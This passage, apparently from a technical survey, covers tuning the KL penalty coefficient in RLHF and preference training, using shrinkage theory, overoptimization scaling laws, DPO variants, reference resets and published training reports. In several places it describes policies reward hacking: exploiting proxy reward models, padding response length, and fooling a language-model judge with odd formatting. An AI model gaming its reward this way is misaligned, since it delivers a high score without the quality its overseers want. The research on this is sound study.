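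ASSURE, the method of Chen and colleagues, replaces the sharp threshold with a steep but smooth one. Let Y be an option's score, k the cost of accepting it, and δ the threshold. The estimated payoff from the option is

(Y − k) · F(u) − (σ/w) · f(u), where u = (Y − δ)/(σw).

F is a smooth step from zero to one, f is its slope, and w controls the width of the step. ASSURE averages this estimate over all options. For example, let σ = 1, w = 0.5 and k = δ = 0, and let F be the normal distribution function. An option with a score of 3 then contributes 3.00, one with a score of 1 contributes 0.87, and one exactly at the threshold contributes −0.80. The negative contributions near the threshold offset the inflated scores of options that were accepted by luck.

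To balance bias against variance, Chen and colleagues recommend the wavy function f(u) = sin(u)/(πu), with w = 1/√(2 log n) for n options. With 1,000 options, the bias for each option is then less than 0.0001 times the gap between that option's true value and its cost.

If F is the normal distribution function, the method has a useful interpretation as data splitting. Draw a standard normal number Q and form

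Y₁ = Y + σwQ and Y₂ = Y − (σ/w)Q.

The errors in Y₁ and Y₂ are independent, even though both come from the same score, so the decision maker can choose with Y₁ and evaluate the choice with Y₂. With w = 1/3, this works like using 90% of the data for the choice and 10% for the evaluation. ASSURE averages over all possible values of Q, so the result doesn't depend on one random draw.

Developers with only one reward score per response could in principle split it the same way. They would train on Y₁ and test each β on Y₂, though they would first need to know σ². Any error shared by all the reward models would also remain in both halves.

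### When the prior is wrong

An empirical Bayes method might estimate the prior and accept every option whose posterior mean exceeds its cost. This rule is optimal if the assumed form of the prior is correct. Chen and colleagues propose using the prior only to derive a family of thresholds, then choosing the one with the highest estimated payoff.

The 100 projects show why this can help. Their true values are 1 or −1, but an analyst might assume they are normally distributed with the correct mean and variance. The table again covers the case where there are enough projects to determine each threshold precisely.

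| Rule | Threshold | True performance |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every positive average | 0 | 2.97 |
| Empirical Bayes with a normal prior | 1.00 | 6.40 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.91 | 6.79 |
| Best threshold | 0.61 | 7.48 |

The normal prior still more than doubles the performance, but its threshold is too strict. With enough projects, ASSURE would find a threshold close to the best one, because it estimates the payoff without assuming any distribution for the true values. Choosing the prior by SURE for squared error doesn't help in problems of this kind because, as Chen and colleagues point out, it leads to the same decisions as fitting the normal prior by maximum likelihood.

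They also simulated 1,500 options whose average value depended on the noise level in a complicated way, and fitted rules that assumed a simpler, incorrect relationship. Accepting every positive score gave an average of 0.201 per option, and the best rule in the simpler family gave 0.278. Ordinary empirical Bayes gave 0.228 and SURE gave 0.227, closing about 35% of the gap between those two. ASSURE gave 0.267, closing 86% of it.

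On real data, ASSURE's advantage depended on how good the prior was. In selecting neighbourhoods with high economic mobility, it improved on ordinary empirical Bayes for simple priors and made little difference for flexible ones. Another application used a field experiment on racial discrimination at 108 large US employers to choose firms to investigate. On held-out data, linear shrinkage tuned by ordinary empirical Bayes achieved 39% less than a method that estimated the whole distribution of discrimination. ASSURE reduced this gap to 25%, so better tuning helped less than a better model of the true values.

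When values of 1 and −1 are about equally common, accepting every positive score is already nearly optimal, and ASSURE does slightly worse because it has to estimate the threshold. Its expected shortfall from the best rule in the family shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n in the worst case, and to 1/n if the best threshold is unique and lies well inside the permitted range.

The method can also identify the conditions under which an existing rule makes sense. Using data from 331 experiments at Netflix, Chen and colleagues found that the conventional requirement of a score 1.96 standard errors above zero would make sense if launching a feature cost about twice the median effect. If launching had no cost, the best threshold would be close to zero. Developers could similarly use β = β₀/B to calculate the β₀ implied by their current coefficient.

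### Tuning on logged data

When the only data available are records of an older policy's actions and the resulting rewards, developers can use off-policy evaluation to estimate how well a new policy would perform. This often relies on the same reweighting that they can apply to samples from the reference. Yuta Saito and Masahiro Nomura showed in 2024 that tuning with these estimates can do harm, because a search over many settings is prone to the optimizer's curse even when each estimate is unbiased. They proposed corrections that make the search more cautious.

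Matej Cief, Branislav Kveton and Michal Kompan argue that cross-validation can work in this setting, contrary to a common belief. They used it to choose between evaluation methods and to tune them. The two findings are compatible, because held-out records can help to choose a good estimator without making it safe to search many policies for the highest estimate.

### Which method won, and how close the problems are to training

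The best method depended mainly on how much data each decision had and on whether the assumed prior was right.

| Problem | Data for each decision | Best method | Weaker methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated stocking | 20 observations | Shrinkage chosen by leave-one-out | No shrinkage |
| Drug-store stocking | 10 days of sales | Shrinkage chosen by leave-one-out | James–Stein formula, no shrinkage |
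| Yes-or-no outcomes with a misleading anchor | About 10 observations | No shrinkage, which leave-one-out also chose | Any large amount of shrinkage |
| Estimating the value of 100 decisions | 3 observations | Variance Gradient Correction | Leave-one-out, apparent performance |
| Drone dispatch | 2 or 100 predictions | Variance Gradient Correction | Cross-validation |
| Simulated selection with a wrong prior | 1 score with known noise | ASSURE | Empirical Bayes, SURE for squared error |
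| Choosing firms to investigate | 1 estimate per firm | Empirical Bayes with a flexible prior | ASSURE with linear shrinkage, ordinary linear shrinkage |

These problems resemble reward training. Each prompt is like one of the small decision problems, with a few noisy scores of its own and a tuning setting that it shares with thousands of others. The average reward is linear in the policy's probabilities, as the payoff is in the project and drone examples, so tuning for the payoff itself should have the same advantage in reward training. A developer who chose β to minimise the squared error of the reward estimates would make the same mistake as the analyst who chose thresholds by SURE.

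The errors are less similar to a reward model's. In nearly all these experiments they averaged zero and were independent across decisions, and the researchers knew their variance or could estimate it from repeated observations. A reward model usually gives one score per response, and its errors can be systematic. It is also harder to justify assuming that they are normal. Each estimate in the discrimination study averaged over roughly 125 job listings, which makes its error close to normal, but a reward model's score isn't an average of many independent measurements.

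The options in these experiments, a store's possible stock levels or the 100 projects, are also fixed in advance, and testing another amount of shrinkage takes little computation. Training a language model at a new β takes much longer, and the new policy may give responses unlike any that have been scored. The closest match to these experiments is therefore a system that samples a fixed set of responses for each prompt and reweights them by their rewards. The Variance Gradient Correction and score splitting would need little change for such a system if σ² is known and the reward model's errors on different responses are independent.

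## Experiments on generative models scored by a second reward

To find the best coefficient for a language model, researchers need a true reward they can measure thousands of times. Human ratings cost too much for that, so most experiments use a second reward model or an automatic judge.

### Gold reward that rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced the standard design in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters, trained on human preferences, and treated its score, the gold reward, as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored the policy's responses with both the proxy and the gold model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*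 (2023) explains that the gold model is usually much larger than the proxy because human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture, and the difference in size imitates this.

Gao and colleagues optimised the policies in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the reference and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the reference, and let the reference have a gold reward of zero. The gold reward then followed

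- d(a − k · d) for best-of-n,
- d(a − k · log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants a and k are α and β in the paper. Both curves rise and then fall. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(a/k − 1), where the gold reward equals k · d. If a = 1 and k = 0.4, the gold reward peaks at 1.8, at a KL divergence of 20. Reducing k to 0.3 raises the peak gold reward to 3.1 and moves it to a KL divergence of 106.

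With larger proxies, the gold reward peaked later and higher. In reinforcement learning, a was nearly the same for every proxy size and k changed smoothly with the number of parameters. More preference data also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimisation, although the constants varied less regularly. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Quadrupling the data helped substantially, but making four passes over the same data had no effect. These results agree with the shrinkage account, in which a more reliable reward justifies a larger move from the reference.

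A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. A divergence target chosen for a small policy might therefore work for a larger one if the reward model stays the same. The target wouldn't transfer between methods, because reinforcement learning required a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain.

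Because the curves have only two constants to fit, developers could also collect true scores for a few early checkpoints and calculate where the peak should be. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. For reinforcement learning, however, the location of the peak is sensitive to the fit. Raising a/k from 2.5 to 2.75 moves the peak from 20 nats to 33.

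In the normal model from the earlier sections, both rewards rise in proportion to d, and the true reward rises B times as fast as the proxy reward. Gao and colleagues derive the same shrinkage factor for independent normal noise. They suggest comparing a with the slope of the proxy reward to measure how much optimisation is lost to such noise. Independent normal noise would never make the gold reward fall, so it can't explain the remaining term, which contains k.

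### Is the penalty only a way of stopping early?

In one set of runs, Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty. At a given KL divergence from the reference, penalised policies had a higher proxy reward than unpenalised ones but the same gold reward. The penalty only made the gold reward level off sooner. They describe this effect as akin to early stopping, and warn that it may be sensitive to other training settings.

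This seems to leave little for β to do. But early stopping is itself a form of shrinkage, as Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, show for regression. Gradient descent from zero with very small steps, stopped at time t, keeps a fraction

1 − exp(−ts)

of the unpenalised solution in each direction, where s measures how much the inputs vary in that direction. Ridge regression keeps s/(s + λ). If t = 1/λ, a direction with s = λ keeps 63% with early stopping and 50% with ridge, and a direction with s = 10λ keeps nearly 100% and 91%.

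Ali and colleagues prove that with t = 1/λ, the expected squared error of early stopping is at most 1.69 times that of ridge, for any inputs and true coefficients. If the analyst tunes each method to minimise the error averaged over a prior on the coefficients, the ratio is between 1 and 1.22.

For policies, stopping early and penalising KL give exactly the same results in an ideal case. Suppose the policy can represent any distribution, and each training step maximises the expected reward minus 1/ε times the KL divergence from the current policy. Each step then multiplies each response's probability by exp(εr) and rescales. After steps with a total size of t, the result is proportional to π_ref · exp(tr), which is the tilted policy for β = 1/t.

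So the shrinkage account roughly predicts the finding that the penalty acts like early stopping, but the extra proxy reward is harder to explain. If the errors were independent normal noise, a fraction B of any extra proxy reward would be real. Here, all the proxy reward that the penalty added at each KL divergence was error. Either the proxy's errors were systematic, or real training strayed from the ideal path in a way that happened to help. PPO, the algorithm used, also limits how far each step moves from a recent policy, so it restrained even the runs without a KL penalty. Gao and colleagues don't know why this indirect restraint led to less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty.

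In practice, this means developers should tune β and the length of training together. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) shows that when the ridge penalty is below its best value, stopping early can improve the result to about what the best penalty would give. When the penalty is at or above that value, stopping before convergence doesn't help. A β that looks ideal in a short pilot run may therefore be too small for a longer one.

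### Preference training without a reward model

Methods such as DPO, which train directly on preferences, also overoptimise. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO, IPO, which replaces DPO's loss with a squared error, and SLiC, which replaces it with a hinge loss. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of β for each method. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with ones from the dataset, and the models' win rates served as the gold reward.

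For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but about the same error as a quadratic in d, the square root of the KL divergence. The smallest model overoptimised almost immediately. IPO reached lower divergences at the same β and overoptimised less.

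Training time mattered here too. Runs with a small β often did best after only a quarter of the data and then got worse. Comparing coefficients only at the end of training would understate how well small values can do, because those runs had trained too long.

In the same study, win rate had almost no correlation with how accurately the implied reward predicted preferences for DPO and SLiC. The apparent correlation for IPO came entirely from differences in model size. These results cast doubt on choosing β by cross-validating the accuracy of a DPO policy's implied reward, which would take less work than judging the text the policy generates. Developers need those judgments to choose β.

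A strong penalty also didn't remove the simplest error, which is to write longer responses. Rafailov and colleagues regressed the log-ratio between the trained policy and the reference on response length. Length explained more of the variation when the penalty was strong and when the model was small. They suggest that a model with little room to change learns simple features first. Ridge regression has the same property, since it shrinks the directions of highest variance least. If the easiest way to raise the proxy reward is to write more, a larger β will reduce the total change in the policy but may increase the share due to length.

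### HedgeTune

Khalaf and colleagues turned the zero-covariance condition described under cross-validation into a tuning procedure called HedgeTune. It applies to methods that sample several responses from the reference and choose among them using the proxy reward. It tunes n in best-of-n, or λ in soft best-of-n, the exp(λr) sampling described earlier. Their own method, best-of-Poisson, draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, samples that many responses, and keeps the best.

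Khalaf and colleagues convert proxy rewards to percentiles, so that the reference model's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1. They state a theorem that if raising the setting shifts probability smoothly toward higher percentiles, the average true reward has at most one turning point. It can therefore rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. In the last case the turning point is the worst setting, so a tuning method must check that it has found a maximum.

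The theorem is stated for any bounded true reward, which is too general. Suppose the true reward is 1 for responses between the 50th and 80th percentiles of the proxy reward and above the 98th, and 0 for the rest. If we tilt the reference by exp(λu), where u is the percentile, the average true reward is 0.32 at λ = 0, 0.40 at λ = 3, 0.30 at λ = 12 and 0.86 at λ = 100, so it has two turning points. The conclusion holds for tilted policies if the true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy reward increases. This is plausible for a proxy that fails only at the top of its range, but developers would have to check it.

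The procedure has three steps:

- Collect a sample of responses with both proxy and true scores, and convert the proxy scores to percentiles.
- Write the slope of the average true reward with respect to the setting as an average over this sample.
- Find the setting where the slope is zero, by bisection or Newton's method.

For best-of-n, the slope of the average true reward with respect to n is the average of R(u) · (1 + n log u) · uⁿ⁻¹ over percentiles u of the proxy reward, where R(u) is the true reward at that percentile. For example, R(u) = u − ½u¹⁰ follows the proxy closely until near the top and then drops. With this R, the slope is zero at n = 6.3. The average true reward rises from 0.45 with one sample to 0.67 with six, then falls toward 0.50 as n grows.

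The procedure needs true scores only once, so they can come from a source too expensive for regular use. Best-of-Poisson also makes the result relevant to trained policies, because at the same average reward, its KL divergence from the reference is within 0.007 nats of the tilted policy's. Developers could therefore use it to imitate a range of tilted policies without training any of them. However, the match applies to policies tilted by percentiles, so the best μ doesn't translate directly into a β for the original rewards. Like reweighting, the method needs more computation far from the reference.

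Khalaf and colleagues first tested the approach on 60,000 responses to a single prompt, using a proxy they had made wrong only at the top of its range. Even when only the top 5% of scores were misleading, true reward was about 10% higher with soft best-of-n at the best λ than with best-of-n once n reached about 50.

In a more realistic test, they trained small proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 preferences labelled by a gold model, with either no label noise or 25% noise. They scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Where a noisy proxy led to overoptimisation, a suitable n or μ stopped at the peak gold reward, and soft best-of-n with a tuned λ reached the same peak without the later decline. For proxies that disagreed with the gold reward throughout, the best λ was zero, which leaves the reference model unchanged. The results show that a good setting exists even with noisy labels. They are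 weaker evidence that a few hundred human ratings would be enough to find it, because the experiment had millions of gold scores available.

### Training toward a target reward

Developers can choose how high training should push the proxy reward instead of choosing a KL coefficient. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) first trained policies without a KL penalty to find the value of each reward at which a separate evaluation score began to fall. They then trained new policies to hit those values while staying as close as possible to the reference policy.

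With one reward, setting a target θ for the average proxy reward is another way of choosing β. Minimising the KL divergence subject to that target gives the tilted policy whose average proxy reward is θ. Training finds the matching β by giving the reward more weight when its average is below θ and less when it is above. For the three responses with proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and true rewards of 0, 1 and 0, the average true reward peaks when the average proxy reward is 1. A policy trained toward that target would reach β = 1.12, the best coefficient found earlier.

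The experiments used GPT-2, a dataset of everyday conversations and two rewards. One reward measured similarity to a reference reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the right intent, such as asking a question. The evaluation score averaged other measures of wording and diversity. Because the two rewards were correlated, the pair of reward values at which the evaluation score was highest differed from the values found by training on each reward alone, and using the pair worked better.

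Two of the constrained methods beat ordinary training with fixed weights when both approaches used ten preliminary runs for tuning. The better one was also more stable when training lasted three times as long, which suggests that reward targets depend less on training time than fixed weights do. Raising or lowering the targets by 10% made the results worse. Lower targets sped up early progress but reduced the final score, and higher targets brought back overoptimisation.

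Moskovitz and colleagues also searched for the targets within a single run, using occasional evaluation scores and the gradient-free Nelder–Mead algorithm. The search found good targets with much less computation. They caution that the range of feasible targets was small, so the search may have started near a good answer. All their methods need some access to the true objective. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applies constrained training to a learned reward model and uses a gold model to locate the reward model's turning point.

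### Moving the reference

The experiments so far kept the reference policy fixed. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) tested reference resets, which replace the reference with the current policy every 200 training steps. The task was again summarising Reddit posts. An 8-billion-parameter gold model labelled the training preferences and judged the final summaries. The table gives win rates against reference summaries.

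| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

For the smaller Pythia model, no fixed β that they tried matched the resets at any KL divergence.

In theory, resetting the reference should only weaken the penalty. Each round multiplies the current policy's probabilities by exp(r/β), so the optimal policy after k rounds is the same as with a fixed reference and a coefficient of β/k. Ackermann and colleagues compared a run with resets at β = 0.3 to one with a fixed reference at β = 0.06. At the point where the two should have matched, their proxy rewards were similar, but the gold reward was much higher with resets. Keeping the original reference and lowering the coefficient to β/i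 in round i helped noticeably, but less than resets did.

Ridge regression shows what a moving reference does to shrinkage. The first fit keeps s/(s + λ) of the unpenalised solution. If the analyst then shrinks toward this fit instead of toward zero, the next fit closes the same fraction of the remaining gap. After k rounds the fraction kept is

1 − (λ/(s + λ))ᵏ.

With s = λ, this is 50%, 75% and 88% after one, two and three rounds. Given enough rounds, the shrinkage disappears. With many rounds and a proportionally larger λ, the formula approaches the one for early stopping, so in regression the choice between one strong pull and many small ones changes the error only modestly.

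In Bayesian terms, the second reference already contains the proxy's evidence, so the next round counts it again. If the original reference was a good guide to quality, resets gradually discard its information. The number of resets becomes another setting to tune, and a fixed β no longer limits the total movement from the original reference.

Shrinkage therefore can't explain why resets improved the gold reward so much. Ackermann and colleagues argue that hacked rewards tend to be sharp peaks, and that long training near a recent reference settles the policy in flatter regions where the reward model is more trustworthy. Within each round of their experiments, the gradient of the policy's reward first jumped and then shrank. The reward model became more accurate on the policy's own responses as the gradient shrank. Their proof assumes continuous actions and a smooth true reward, assumptions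 that only loosely describe text.

The advantage also didn't carry over to every task. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, Qwen models of three sizes won 17.4%, 27.1% and 49.2% of comparisons when trained with resets, and 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8% when trained with a fixed reference. Penalising large gradients directly, with no KL penalty, gave 18.5%, 29.2% and 59.2%. Resets changed DPO's win rates on the summarising task by less than two percentage points.

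### Do noisier rewards need a stronger penalty?

The shrinkage account predicts that β should increase with the noise in the reward. Ackermann and colleagues' experiments on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, allow a rough test because a program can check the final answers. The researchers trained the same models with either a nearly exact rule-based reward or scores from a small language model, which odd formatting could fool. The table gives accuracy on test problems.

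| Reward | Model | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule | 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Judge | 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge | 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The KL penalty hurt or made little difference when the reward was accurate, and it prevented a collapse when the larger model could exploit the judge. For the smaller model with the judge, the gain was within the variation between runs. These results fit the prediction without relying on a gold reward model. But Ackermann and colleagues used β = 0.05 in these runs without tuning it for the task, so the table doesn't show how the best coefficient changes. The gradient penalty did better in every row, so distance from the reference wasn't the best measure of risk.

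Other researchers vary the penalty between examples. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *β-DPO*, trained Pythia models on preference pairs whose responses were either close in quality or far apart. With close pairs, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the win rate from 42% to 33%. With pairs that were far apart, a larger β tended to help. Their method therefore sets

β = β₀ · [1 + a(M − M₀)]

for each batch, where M is the average gap between preferred and rejected responses according to the policy's implied reward, M₀ is a running average of M, and a is between 0 and 1.

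At first this looks like the opposite of the prediction, because annotators disagree most about close pairs. What matters for shrinkage, though, is how precisely the labels determine the difference in reward. If annotators prefer the better response with probability p, the difference estimated from n comparisons has a variance of about

1/(n · p(1 − p)).

This is 4/n when p = 0.5 and 21/n when p = 0.95. The estimated difference is noisier for lopsided pairs, so a larger β for them agrees with the prediction. Wu and colleagues give a different explanation, that close pairs are more informative and lopsided ones encourage overfitting. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations, because the rejected responses in the lopsided pairs also came from a different source, a small language model.

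The formula can set β too low for mislabelled pairs. If the policy strongly prefers the response that the annotator rejected, M is very negative and β falls, although a suspicious label calls for more caution. Wu and colleagues filter out such outliers before calculating β. They adjust β by batch because they found that a separate β for every pair could make training unstable.

*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) introduces ε-DPO, which adjusts β for each pair according to how clearly the policy distinguishes the preferred response from the rejected one. The paper reports that ε-DPO outperformed both β-DPO and a version of DPO with reference resets. This suggests that the instability came from Wu and colleagues' criterion rather than from adjusting β for each pair.

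*GARDO* (He, Ye et al., 2025) makes the most direct use of uncertainty, in image generation. It applies the KL penalty only to the roughly 10% of images whose proxy reward looks least trustworthy. To find these images, it ranks each image in a batch by its proxy reward and by two other reward models, then flags those that the proxy ranks much higher than the others do. It also resets the reference model periodically and gives good images extra reward for being unusual.

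Stable Diffusion 3.5 was trained on two proxy rewards, one for rendering text correctly and one for following instructions about objects. The table compares these proxies with HPSv3, a model that predicts human preferences and was not used in training.

| Method | Text proxy | HPSv3 | Object proxy | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.58 | 9.70 | 0.63 | 9.70 |
| No penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 0.94 | 6.91 |
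| Penalty on every image, β = 0.01 | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.81 | 10.17 |
| Selective penalty and resets | 0.91 | 9.22 | 0.95 | 8.61 |
| The same with extra credit for variety | 0.92 | 9.75 | 0.95 | 9.27 |

The selective penalty kept almost all of the gain on the proxy and avoided much of the loss on HPSv3. A uniform penalty had the highest HPSv3 score on both tasks, so the better method depends on how much the developers value the proxy task. The selective runs also included resets and used a larger β of 0.04 on the flagged images, so the comparison changes several things at once.

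He and colleagues' measure flags images that the proxy overrates relative to other models, but not those it underrates. It therefore isn't quite noise variance either, since shrinkage for random noise would treat both kinds of error alike. Because the penalty relies on other models, it can catch systematic errors that retraining the same reward model would miss, as long as the other models don't share them.

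### From gold rewards to human judgement

These experiments treat the gold reward as correct, including its errors. If the gold model overrates long or confident answers, a proxy trained on its labels will learn to do the same, and the policy will appear to improve. On AlpacaFarm, GPT-4.1 Nano both supplied the training preferences and judged the final responses, so the experiment couldn't detect GPT-4.1 Nano's biases. With human judges, the true reward might start to fall earlier, and the best β would be larger than the β that maximizes the gold reward.

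The gold model's labels are also more consistent than human labels. Gao and colleagues always marked the response with the higher gold reward as better, whereas human annotators in the projects cited earlier agreed with one another only about 70% of the time. Khalaf and colleagues added 25% random label noise, which simulates careless errors but not errors that many annotators share.

The gold model is probably least reliable far from the reference policy, where the experiments depend on it most. It was trained on human judgments of ordinary responses, and a policy that far away may produce text unlike any of them. A heavily optimised policy could also exploit weaknesses that the proxy and the gold model share, even though it trained only on the proxy. Comparisons between methods at the same moderate KL divergence are therefore more trustworthy than the exact location of a peak. Developers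 could check a peak by asking people to compare responses from policies on either side of it, which takes far fewer ratings than measuring the whole curve.

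## How training reports say the coefficient is set

Developers rarely have a gold reward to show where the true reward peaks. Published training reports describe simpler methods: fixing β at a round number, adjusting it to keep the KL divergence near a target, or dropping the penalty.

### Holding the divergence at a target

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler and co-authors found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different divergences. To make runs comparable, they let a controller adjust β during training. At each step it computes the relative error

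e = (KL − target)/target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2,

and multiplies β by 1 + 0.1e. If the policy has moved too far, β rises, but by at most 2% per step.

Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona (2025), in *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic*, use a coarser rule to train small models to analyse scientific arguments. They multiply β by 1.5 when the measured divergence is more than 20% above a target of 0.03, and divide it by 1.5 when the divergence is more than 20% below. They also keep β between 0.02 and 0.15, however far the policy drifts. Five consecutive corrections in the same direction take β from one limit to the other, which would take the 2019 controller about 100 steps.

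A target for the KL divergence needs a unit, either nats per token or nats per answer. An average divergence of 0.03 nats per token adds up to 6 nats over a 200-token answer, while 0.03 nats over the whole answer would leave the policy almost identical to the reference.

With the controller, developers have to choose the target instead of β, but they no longer have to adjust β to the scale of the rewards themselves.

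The controller also responds to noise, though only by accident. In the normal case, the divergence is (τ² + σ²)/(2β²), so holding it fixed makes β proportional to √(τ² + σ²). If developers set a target that would be right for a perfect proxy, but the proxy has as much noise as signal, the controller raises β by a factor of 1.41, while the best factor is 2. This still achieves 83% of the best improvement, whereas leaving β unchanged would achieve none. But the controller would raise β by the same factor if the extra variance were all signal and no correction were needed.

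### The discrepancy principle

Scientists who reconstruct a sharp image from blurred, noisy measurements also replace a penalty weight with a target, but they derive the target from the noise. Under the discrepancy principle, which Vladimir Morozov proposed in the 1960s, they strengthen the penalty until the difference between the reconstruction and the measurements is about as large as the noise would produce. For N measurements with noise variance σ², the total squared difference should be Nσ², because a closer fit would partly reproduce the noise.

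We can apply this to the rule that keeps a fraction b of each measurement. The misfit is (1 − b)²S, where S is the sum of the squared measurements, so the principle gives

1 − b = √(Nσ²/S).

Minimising SURE gives the same expression without the square root, so the discrepancy principle shrinks more. When half the variance is noise, the discrepancy principle removes 71% of each measurement instead of 50%, and its expected squared error is 17% higher than the minimum.

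The noise level alone can't determine a KL target, as it can a target for the misfit, because the KL divergence measures distance from the reference rather than from the data. In the normal case, if the penalty is also part of the goal, the best target is B² times the divergence that training at β₀ would reach. With a reliability of one half, the target is a quarter of that divergence. To derive a target this way, developers would need to estimate B, just as they would to derive β.

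### Fixed values and sweeps

Many recent models use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that samples several responses to each prompt and compares their rewards. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) describes how the penalty weakened in GRPO work on checkable problems, from β = 0.04 in the original paper to 0.001 and then, in several projects, to nothing. Other reports fit within this range or just above it:

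- *ReviewGuard* (2026), on assisting peer review, uses 0.1 "to prevent over-optimization".
- *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses 0.001 for GSM8K.
- *DeepTool* (2026), on reasoning with tools, uses zero and relies on a limit on the size of each update.

These numbers are hard to compare because the rewards have different units. GRPO usually divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation, which is equivalent to multiplying β by the standard deviation on the reward's original scale. With a pass-or-fail reward, a stated β of 0.04 is 0.02 on that scale when half the responses pass and 0.004 when 1% do. With a learned reward, noise increases the standard deviation and so strengthens the penalty in the same proportion as a KL target does.

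Few reports compare several values of the KL coefficient, β. In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tried three, using a learned preference model to label new pairs of responses in each round. After three rounds, the win rates on general instructions were 92.3% at β = 0.1, 92.8% at 0.03 and 92.1% at 0.01. These differences are about as large as the reported variation between runs. The same preference model judged the comparisons, so the test could not reveal its errors. The middle value also did best on GSM8K, with 78.4% against 77.3% and 77.8%. This is slightly better evidence because GSM8K problems have known answers. Zhang and colleagues changed the weight on exploration along with β, so the sweep doesn't isolate the effect of the KL penalty.

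The work on consistency gives the most explicit advice on choosing β. It rewards a long answer for its word overlap with the model's answers to paraphrases of the same question, so a model could maximise the reward by giving the same empty answer every time. The paper recommends starting near 0.05 and choosing β by having a language model judge the accuracy of answers to a small held-out set. It warns against choosing β by the training reward, which keeps rising as β falls, and recommends raising β if the wording becomes more uniform while judged accuracy falls.

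This is cross-validation with an outside judge, whose errors are unlikely to resemble those of a word-overlap score. At β = 0.05, judged accuracy rose from 74% to 78% on one set of questions and fell from 61% to 59% on another. These results show that 0.05 was adequate, but not that it was the best value.

### Do exact rewards go with weaker penalties?

If β = β₀/B, the KL penalty should be weaker when a program can check the answer than when a model estimates its quality. Several training reports are consistent with this.

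The consistency project used no penalty when it had correct answers to score against, and a coefficient of 0.05 when it didn't. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek's technical report on an open model, says that the best penalty strength varied by domain, and that a weak penalty or none could improve results in mathematics. This is the most relevant evidence from a large-scale developer, but it doesn't establish that reward noise caused the difference between domains.

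Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trained two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems at β = 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1, and performance fell as β rose. In a separate experiment on predicting the inputs and outputs of code, training without a penalty did better than training at β = 0.1. Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, also found that smaller coefficients gave higher and more stable accuracy on mathematics, although their penalty pulled the policy toward a sharpened version of the original model.

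This support is weaker than it looks because the experiments measured only accuracy. With an exact reward, the best β for accuracy is zero in theory, whatever happens with noisier rewards. A better test would vary the noise in the reward and find the best β at each level. Developers also have other reasons to drop the penalty. Shah and colleagues mention work that dropped it to encourage exploration and to save the memory the reference model uses.

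Mittal and colleagues cite four projects that report better performance without a KL penalty, but also three large-scale training recipes that keep one.

Some evidence goes against the prediction. Shah and colleagues trained a model on Countdown, a number puzzle whose answers a program can check, using responses from versions of the policy that were 5 to 20 updates old. Large training runs often use older responses like these to save time. Training was unstable without a penalty, and β = 0.005 stabilised it. *Target Policy Optimization* reports that GRPO collapsed without a KL penalty when the only reward came at the end of a sequence. That penalty pulled the policy toward the recent version that had generated the data, not toward a fixed reference.

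In these cases, the noise is in the training updates rather than the reward. Even if every reward is correct, a small or outdated sample can point the update in the wrong direction. The reliability B doesn't include this noise, so a developer with a perfect checker could still need a penalty. The best coefficient would then depend on the learning rate and the age of the data.

### A vanishing penalty and no penalty

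When the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the tilted policy's odds of passing are the reference's odds multiplied by exp(1/β). The table shows the pass rates this gives at the four coefficients that Shah and colleagues tested on mathematics.

| β | Reference passes 1% | Reference passes 10% | Reference passes 50% |
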